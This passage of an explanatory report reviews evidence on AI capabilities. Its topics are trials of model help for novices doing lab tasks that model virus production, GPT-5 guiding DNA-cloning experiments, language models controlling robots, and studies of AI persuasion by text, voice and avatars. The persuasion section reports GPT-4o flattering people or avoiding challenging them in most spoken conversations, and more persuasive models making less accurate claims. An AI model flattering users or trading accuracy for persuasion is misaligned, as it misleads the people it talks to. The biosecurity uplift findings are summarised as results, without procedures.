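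The researchers recruited ten laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab. Five could use o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each had two attempts at a harmless three-day task with bacteria. Three people with o1 and one without it finished on the first attempt. After the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished. If o1 made no difference, its group would still have at least four of the seven successes half the time by chance. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

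The most relevant observations come from the design stage, when volunteers did use a version of ChatGPT with video and sound. They found the spoken and visual guidance distracting and mostly went back to text, although Romero-Severson and colleagues had expected untrained people to prefer it. Some disliked the voice or its frequent questions, and some had trouble pointing the camera at their work. ChatGPT also often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

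The invented red button shows that a camera can make advice sound specific without making it correct. But the researchers had no comparison group at this stage, and they also changed the interface when they switched to o1, so the trouble may have come from poor image understanding, an awkward interface or both. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and voice to be essential to an AI laboratory assistant.

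### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, models were doing very well on written laboratory questions. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether this ability would help beginners in a real laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with or without AI. The 76 people in the group without AI could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with safety classifiers turned off. GPT-5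 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the study.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
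|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | *P* = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | *P* = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first row represents only four people with models and five without, so it is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The last row uses more of the data, but the researchers devised that analysis after seeing the results. It suggests a modest benefit and makes an average effect above 2.6-fold unlikely.

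For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more people with models reached the step than people without them, and those with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A test that records only complete success would not show these differences.

Beginners gained far more from models in tasks done on a computer than at the bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used written questions and computer tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. An odds ratio differs from a ratio of success rates, but both effects are clear, unlike the effect at the bench.

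### Did the photographs help?

In the Active Site trial, 60% of participants with access to models sent them photographs. The number of images a person sent did not predict success at growing cells (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). This is weak evidence against a benefit, because people chose when to send a picture, and those whose cells were dying had more reason to ask for help. Their difficulties could hide any benefit from the photographs.

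Both groups in the trial could watch YouTube, and both rated it more helpful than any single model. Since even the novices without AI could watch someone perform a technique, the trial measured what models added when video was already available. Models may add much more for someone with only written instructions. The ratings also suggest that seeing a technique performed helps a great deal, even if sending a model a photograph of one's own attempt may not.

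To isolate the effect of images, a trial would have to give everyone the same model and let only half of them upload images. If images raised success at a task from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 350 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Active Site's trial, the largest of its kind, had fewer than 80 in each group.

Other evidence is more limited. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no participant numbers, comparison group or effect size. Hong and colleagues found no such link between heavier use and success. They group a 2025 Anthropic study with earlier laboratory work that was very small, short or both.

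### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

One explanation for the disappointing trial is that models cannot pass on tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, points to another cause. The participants' notebooks and conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice about a step that needed no manual skill.

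In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, which raises the success rate to 41% (12 of 29).

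The 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, about half of those who attempted the task had a plan that could not work. A photograph of the bench would not have helped them, because their mistake was in reading DNA sequences, which are text. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, a repeat of the trial could show a larger benefit from the models. Image input would also be more likely to make a difference, because fewer people would fail before reaching the steps where it could help.

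### What did experimental feedback add for GPT-5?

A model can also direct experiments while people or machines carry them out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes such an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a common method for copying DNA in bacteria, and human scientists tested them in the lab and sent back the measurements. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA.

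GPT-5 improved two stages, and most of the 79-fold gain came from the one without repeated feedback. For the first stage, in which pieces of DNA are joined, it proposed 44 variants over five rounds and saw the best results of each round before the next. The best variant to survive retesting came from the fifth round and improved the outcome 2.6-fold. For the second stage, in which bacteria take up the DNA, GPT-5 made 13 proposals in a single round, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement. Experiments were still needed for the second stage, since nobody could have known beforehand which of the 13 would work.

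Even for the first stage, the results don't establish that GPT-5 learned from its earlier attempts. If all 44 variants had been equally promising guesses, the best would still have turned up in the last of five similar rounds about one time in five. The feedback was also noisy. The scientists measured each variant once during the search, and many of the top eight showed smaller effects when retested. A lucky measurement could have steered the next round in the wrong direction.

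OpenAI doesn't report two comparisons that would have made the test better. A run in which GPT-5 made the same number of proposals without seeing any results would show what the feedback added. Giving biologists or ordinary optimisation software the same number of attempts would show whether GPT-5 was needed. OpenAI also cautions that the improvements are specific to this set-up, and it doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the simpler standard one in most uses.

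*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why feedback is harder to use in biology than in mathematics. A model can try huge numbers of mathematical solutions because a computer can check each one at almost no cost. Biological experiments are slow and expensive, and a result may answer only part of the question, so choosing the next experiment well matters much more.

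Models are not yet good at that choice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed they often had the knowledge they needed. The criteria reward agreement with what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a different but sensible plan would lose points.

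### When robots do the bench work

Red Queen Bio also tried using a robot for part of the scientists' manual work. It worked with the company Robot on Rails to build a system in which a language model turned written instructions into robot actions, a vision system located the equipment and a planner worked out safe movements. With one of GPT-5's early variants, the robot achieved a 2.13-fold improvement over the standard method, compared with 2.39-fold for human scientists.

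With either method, the robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. The ratios don't show this difference because each one compares the robot with itself, so the effect of its poor handling cancels out. Such a robot could help a model find out which of two methods is better, but it would be a poor substitute for a technician when the amount produced matters.

OpenAI has also worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to connect GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. Automation makes many more experiments and rounds of feedback practical. But a laboratory that can test thousands of variants may find a good one even if the proposals are mediocre. Separating the model's contribution from the equipment's would require having the same robots test proposals from another source.

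Claims about robot-run laboratories also need checking after the first announcement. In January 2026, the scientists behind A-Lab, which combined robots and machine learning to make inorganic materials, published a correction to their claims about how novel the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that such a system can be built, but doesn't rely on A-Lab's count of new materials.

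### General models in control of robots

Until recently, engineers usually got robots to handle objects by writing code for each task or training a specialised model on recorded movements. General language models can now do some of this work from camera images. How well they do depends heavily on the software between the model and the robot, much as ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the harness. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot.

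One small test comes close to showing what a camera adds. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the robot using camera images, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it selected ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts, on an easier version of the test. The two Astra set-ups also differed in how the model controlled the arms, so the camera may not explain the whole difference. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers.

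Better models have made the same kind of equipment much more useful. XDOF, a robotics company, tests models on real two-armed robots with 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

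Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same pattern across several benchmarks. Its index compares systems by their odds of beating an older robot model. On that index, the best system improved more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after improving 2.4-fold in the previous year. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. They are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

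### Why 61% and 96% cannot be compared

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a humanoid robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot running the company's specialised models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. These two success rates do not necessarily show which kind of model is better.

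Astra's robot was simulated. Astra had five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. It could keep only the notes and code it had written during practice. The score therefore measures how well a general model adapts to a range of unfamiliar situations after very little practice.

Google DeepMind's robot used models built for robotics to handle real parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Real objects make the work harder because they can slip or jam in ways a simulator may not reproduce, but it is also easier in one respect, since a production line repeats one job in a setting engineers can prepare in advance. The two percentages don't show which effect is larger.

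The comparison also depends on what counts as a success. If each part counts separately and failures are independent, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time will pack ten parts in a row without a mistake only 66% of the time. An attempt in the simulator may already require several actions to go right. Comparing the two systems would require running both on the same robot, with the same tasks, practice and definition of success.

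## Do voice, a visible speaker or web search make a model more persuasive?

Speaking avatars changed people's choices in a simulated shop more than a text chatbot did, but they had no clear effect on donations or on support for climate policy. The few other direct comparisons of voice with text are small or measure something other than a change of opinion. Typed conversation is highly persuasive, and the number of factual claims a model makes seems to affect opinions more than its manner does. How much web search adds is still unknown.

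### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a model that argues for one side, and then rate their agreement again. A control group talks with a model about something unrelated. If both groups start at an average of 50, and the control group ends at 51 and the other group at 61, the effect is 10 points.

Some researchers instead measure the percentage of people who support a policy, and a point on this measure is not equivalent to a point on the first. If a conversation moves everyone from 45 to 55, the effect is 10 points on the first measure. But if anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, support rises from 0% to 100%, which is 100 points on the second.

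A change of opinion may not lead to action, so some experiments also record behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate link.

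Persuasive effects also fade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that among the people they could reach again, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 points after five to ten months.

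### What typed conversation achieves

The 2025 experiments covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model, while others had a typed conversation with the same model. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. Part of this gain probably came from the conversations containing more material, since they lasted nine minutes on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found interactive formats more persuasive than single messages when other factors were held constant.

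Model size mattered less than how developers and users prepared the model. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different post-training (training after the main stage), differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

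The prompt also affected how persuasive models were. Asking them to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only asked them to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral appeals or deep canvassing, a method that relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than the basic prompt.

In the 2026 experiments, people typed to either a model or a human without being told which. The models were 6.0 points more persuasive than championship debaters and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. The model's effect was more than three times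 as large, although the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

But the canvassers had to type and could not paste in prepared text. Fundraisers who work face to face could not use their voice, appearance or bearing in such a test. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more or less persuasive in speech or in person. The result shows how well models persuade in text, but not whether a model would be more persuasive than a canvasser who speaks to people in person.

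Text can also persuade people more than video does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested two ways of persuading Americans to support letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Some watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued for the policy, and others had a typed conversation with a model that argued for it. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the models by 20.3. The models also had more room to argue, writing a median of 614 words per conversation, far more than a speaker can fit into a minute, and they could answer objections.

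These effects are large for political persuasion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two of the 2025 papers, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. But the experimenters paid people to take part in a conversation, whereas advertisers first have to get people's attention.

### Why models persuade so well in text

The most likely explanation for the advantage over human debaters is that the models can supply many facts quickly. In the 2026 experiments, the models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, those models lost 4.2 points and did no better than coached debaters.

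The limits also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between models and people. People who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening persuaded no better than those who relied on facts.

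Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the training and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the experimenters changed more than the number of claims. Slower replies may also have made the limited models duller to talk to, and participants rated those conversations as less enjoyable.

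### What a voice could add, and what it costs

A voice carries tone, emphasis and timing as well as words. It can also create *social presence*, the feeling of dealing with someone instead of reading text. A listener may then trust the model more or find it harder to end the conversation.

A drawback of voice is that speech is slow. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on spoken conversation in which 616 people in Britain took part. Conversations with GPT-4o lasted 10.4 minutes on average and contained about 1,310 words from both sides. In the typed experiments of 2026, the models alone wrote roughly 1,760 words in 14 minutes. Both rates come to about 126 words a minute, but the spoken figure includes the person's words. The experimenters also kept GPT-4o's spoken replies short, so a voice model that gave longer replies could narrow the gap.

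If a model can make fewer claims in speech than in text, social presence has to make up for the lost persuasion. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 lowered the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the missing claims caused that whole drop, and each halving of the number of claims lowers the effect by the same amount, a voice that halved the number of claims would have to add about 2.6 points in other ways to match text. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why a model with a pleasant voice could still be less persuasive than one that writes.

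Spoken conversations with a model can change people's opinions. Frantzi and colleagues told some copies of GPT-4o to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough and others that it had gone too far, without telling them to persuade anyone. Compared with people who had only recorded their own opinions, the first group of listeners moved 0.96 points towards the model's view on a scale from 0 to 10, and the second group moved 0.38 points in the opposite direction, towards the view that feminism had gone too far. GPT-4o introduced new evidence in 98% of the first group's conversations and 88% of the second's. When maintaining that feminism had gone too far, it also responded much less often to the reasons given by people who disagreed. Better arguments may therefore explain the larger effect, though the two sides may also differ in the supply of good arguments and in listeners' willingness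 to accept them.

In the same experiment, GPT-4o flattered people or avoided seriously challenging them in 87% to 98% of conversations. Those people enjoyed the conversation more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. The comparison is imprecise because so few conversations lacked this behavior. Still, if a voice mainly adds similar warmth, it could make a model more likeable without making it much better at changing opinions.

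The experiment had no text group, so it cannot show whether reading the replies would have persuaded people more or less than hearing them. A separate program read GPT-4o's replies aloud, so the results also provide little evidence about a model that can control its own tone of voice.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's text and voice were before it released the model's voice mode. Some of its outside testers had worried that false information would be more convincing when the model delivered it with emotion. At the time, persuasion was one of four dangers in the company's risk framework.

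For text, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which was just enough for a medium risk rating.

More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race either listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, with GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. The AI clips were 78% as persuasive as the human clips, and the AI conversations were 65% as persuasive as the human conversations. A week later, little or no effect remained (0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips). OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

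GPT-4o's lower rating for voice doesn't establish that it was less persuasive in speech than in text. The text test measured opinions on political topics and compared the model with articles written by people. The voice test measured hypothetical party preferences and compared the model with human speakers. A model could be more persuasive by voice than by text and still get a lower rating for voice if human speakers were much more persuasive than human-written articles.

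The 65% and 78% figures also don't show that AI conversations were less persuasive than AI clips, because each is a percentage of the human effect in the same format. If a human conversation moved people by 10 points and a human clip by 5, the AI conversation would have moved them by 6.5 and the AI clip by 3.9. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, and voices and models have changed a lot, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

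### Voice compared directly with text

Whether a voice is more persuasive than text may depend on how it speaks. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, 2024), 212 people interacted with a program that recommended a camera in text, in a standard synthetic voice, or in a voice whose prosody (pitch, stress and rhythm) fitted what the listener already knew. A speaker with good prosody, for example, stresses the new part of a sentence more than the familiar part.

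People who heard the voice with fitted prosody thought better of the brand than people who read the text. They also found the program more human and more attentive to their needs, and these perceptions statistically accounted for the difference. Voorveld and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech may have to reach a certain quality before it helps. Earlier studies, with speech of varying quality, had given mixed results. However, a better opinion of a camera brand just after a recommendation is a modest outcome, and the effect may not carry over to political views people have held for years.

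An experiment with more lifelike technology found no clear advantage for voice. Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, had 92 people spend seven minutes with an AI version of themselves several decades older. Some typed to it, some spoke to it, and some also saw an aged, moving image of their own face. A control group had a neutral conversation. All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves, and none was significantly better than the others. The version with the image most improved how vividly people could picture their future, by a small margin.

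*Future You* had about 23 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations between two versions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a whole typed conversation moved political opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, so *Future You* could have missed a voice effect as large as the effect of that conversation. It also measured a feeling of connection rather than agreement with an argument.

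Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that GPT-5 persuaded people in both text and speech. However, the speech group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript as they listened. The study is enough to show that the method works with speech, but not whether speech or text is more persuasive.

In a much larger experiment, *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people talk by telephone with AI callers. Every caller had the same instructions and was randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. On average, the two kinds of voice were equally persuasive. Callers with female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that clashed with stereotypes about women, while callers with male-sounding voices had no similar disadvantage.

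The experiment shows that the sound of a voice can change the effect of an argument, depending on what listeners expect from the speaker. But every participant heard a voice, so the experiment cannot show what voice adds to text. It suggests that an average could hide gains for some combinations of voice and message and losses for others.

### Speaking avatars and a text chatbot

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) shows the clearest advantage for a richer channel than text. The study randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups spoke about the environment with an animated character: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an ordinary, unnamed woman. The fifth group typed to a text chatbot with an equally ordinary persona, and the sixth had no conversation.

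Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products at the same price in each of four categories, such as shampoo and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging. The table shows each group's difference from the people who had no conversation, adjusted for starting scores. A † marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

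| Conversation | Low-packaging choices out of 4, same day | The same, two months later | Environmental attitudes (1 to 7), same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49† | +0.66† | +0.36† |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61† | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48† | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Ordinary woman | +0.40† | +0.26 | +0.06 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The most useful comparison is between the ordinary-woman avatar and the text chatbot, because they had similar instructions and the same facts. The avatar's group made, on average, 0.4 more low-packaging choices out of four. The avatar had a face and a voice, and people spoke to it instead of typing, so the experiment cannot show which of these made the difference.

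On the other outcomes, no group differed clearly from the people who had no conversation. These outcomes were how much of a bonus people would donate, their willingness to share information about climate change, their support for climate policies and their tendency to deny climate change. With about 95 people in each group, small effects could have gone undetected. The shopping task was also simulated, so nobody paid for or received anything.

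The results after two months are harder to interpret because only half the participants returned, and some had taken part in another session in between. People who had talked with the whale still made more low-packaging choices than people who had no conversation, but direct comparisons did not show that the whale was more effective than the other characters.

The text chatbot's lack of effect is surprising, given how persuasive typed conversation was in the other experiments. One probable reason is that the experimenters gave it little to argue with. It wrote short messages, could bring up one comparison about refill packs, and otherwise gave figures only when asked. The avatars followed the same rule, so the experiment compared the channels after removing the main strength of text, which is making many claims. A chatbot free to make dozens might have matched or beaten the avatars.

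Research on human speakers also suggests modest gains. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a large study that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages, and another that found attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

A model could also present generated pictures or video as evidence, such as a chart or a faked recording of a politician. The avatar experiments don't test this, because their images only gave the speaker a face.

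### Do facts matter more than the channel?

Voice, a visible speaker and web search probably do make a model better at changing opinions. In very large experiments, the number of factual claims explains most of the differences in how persuasive the persuaders were, while the evidence for voice and avatars comes from small groups of participants and covers narrow outcomes. But adding facts doesn't help every model or work for every purpose.

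Chen, Kalla and Le gave current models the instructions that had worked best in 2025, which were to use facts. The instructions made no clear difference overall, though they slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4's results and cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. A model may already use as many facts as it can use well, or may become tedious when told to use more.

Facts also seem less effective at prompting action than at changing opinions. In the petition experiments, a prompt to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions, but the worst for winning signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Supporters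 may need encouragement more than arguments. A voice or a face could help provide it, which would fit the avatars' effect on shopping choices. However, the avatars did not raise donations, which counts against the idea.

Personal data made models only slightly more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on conversations that included details such as age, gender and party. On average, these methods raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points, and none raised it by more than one point. Such data may be less necessary in a conversation, because people reveal much of what matters as they reply.

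Web search would be easy to test in the same way, by giving half the participants a model that can search and the other half the same model without search. The 2025 experiments compared models, prompts, training methods and personal data, and the 2026 experiments limited length and speed, but neither series tested search. The findings about claims suggest that search would probably do little by adding a few more claims, since models already make about 37 in a conversation. On the same assumptions as before, ten extra claims would add about 0.9 points.

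Search could also make a model's claims more accurate, but listeners rarely noticed inaccurate ones. Search should matter more when the argument concerns events after the model's training, or when the listener checks the model's claims. An operator who wants to persuade honestly would gain more from search than one who doesn't mind if the model invents evidence.

Whether people engage with an argument at all may matter much more than any of these differences. When Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot argue openly against people's views on universal basic income, a single conversation moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. When a chatbot worked the same kind of argument into people's everyday use of it over eight weeks, the effect was about 1 point. Voice could therefore matter most by starting conversations that would not otherwise happen, for example if a model phones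 people who would never type to a chatbot. Experiments that pay everyone to take part cannot measure that effect.

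## Were past gains foreseeable, and is the next one?

The arrival of most new inputs and tools was foreseeable, because developers and researchers had shown them in public months or years before ordinary users got them. The size of their effect was much harder to estimate. Image input, browsing, code execution and computer use caused no visible break in the broadest records of AI progress, even though scores on some benchmarks rose sharply. The clearest break since 2023 came with models that reason at length before answering. Image reading is now one of the weakest skills of leading models, and improving it could raise many scores at once. However, past trends are a poor guide to when that might happen.

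### How much warning was there?

OpenAI presented GPT-4's image input in March 2023, six months before ChatGPT subscribers got it. WebGPT used a web browser in 2021, and ChatGPT got one in 2023. OpenAI announced a code interpreter for ChatGPT in March 2023 and gave it to all paying subscribers in July. In computer use, a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Researchers published OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, in April 2024, and Anthropic released computer use to developers that October.

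Anyone who followed the research could have predicted these additions, but not how much they would raise scores. Even estimates based on actual results showed compute-equivalent gains for WebGPT and Toolformer that varied widely from one test to another.

In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues predicted that developers would keep finding cheap improvements of this kind and combining them, which has proved correct. They did not estimate the size of the gains, and said it was unclear how the gains would change with more training compute or how much several additions could achieve together.

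### Did the additions break the trend?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set records on this index between March 2023 and February 2025, excluding those trained to reason at length. The table compares four models with that line. The last column gives the range in which the next record-setting model should fall 90% of the time.

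| Model | Released | What was new | Index | Trend line | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Training on images | 126.2 | 123.0 | 116.4–130.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One network for text, images and sound | 128.8 | 130.5 | 125.0–136.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | Computer use | 134.3 | 133.3 | 128.0–138.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Long reasoning | 142.7 | 134.3 | 129.0–139.2 |

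The three models that brought new inputs or computer use all fall within their ranges, and GPT-4o is below the line. Only o1 falls outside its range, 3.5 points above the top. This is a weak test because the line was partly fitted to the first three models and the ranges are wide. GPT-4o's range spans 11 points, equal to well over a year of progress at the rate of the time, so a new input worth several months of progress would not have stood out.

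The best score on the index also stayed at about 126 between March 2023 and February 2024, the year when ChatGPT gained the most, including a browser, a code interpreter and image input. GPT-4 led for about a year, as The Decoder reports, while later leaders have typically lasted seven weeks. The score probably stayed flat because the index rates models, and connecting a tool to a model that already has a score changes what its users can do but not the score.

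### The break that came with reasoning

Since September 2024, the record on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this index and three other measures, and found that on three of the four, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. But within the same few months, developers let models compute for longer before answering and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results. The trend can't show how much each change contributed.

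The exception was WeirdML V2, where progress didn't speed up. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Perhaps recent training has improved models mainly in settings where they have tools and more attempts. If so, tools would have contributed to the acceleration elsewhere. However, the record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

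The date of the break is uncertain too. Another analysis by Epoch AI dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. GPT-4o came out only a month after April, but it scored below the existing trend, so it probably didn't cause the acceleration.

A second long record is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and kept its old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time was the same, 196 days. Growth has since sped up, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software.

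Epoch AI dates the acceleration in this record to October 2024, the month Anthropic released computer use. The timing is probably a coincidence, because clicking on a screen matters little for most of METR's software tasks, and reasoning models had appeared a month earlier.

METR runs its models in a harness that gives them tools, so its record resembles the "familiar tool" case in the invented example, where a large gap between scores with and without the tool causes no break in the trend. Kwa and colleagues list better tool use, better reasoning and greater reliability among the main reasons for the growth. A tool's benefit can therefore increase gradually over several generations of models, as it did when GPT-6 Astra got far more out of a terminal than GPT-5.6 Sol had.

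A sudden gain could also be too small to notice. If horizons double every seven months, an addition that makes them 1.5 times as long equals about four months of ordinary progress. Estimates of one model's horizon have usually been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so such a gain would look like noise.

### How an average can hide a jump

Suppose an index is the plain average of 20 benchmarks. If a new tool raises the score on one of them from 20 to 60 and changes nothing else, the average rises by only 2 points. Epoch AI's index is more complicated than an average, but it also summarises each model in one number, so a large gain in one field has a limited effect on it.

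GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 166 on the index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Extending Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models to September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, gives 165 to 166, so the model was almost exactly on trend. Yet it far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench Science and on the games of ARC-AGI-3, and the index alone would not have revealed either jump.

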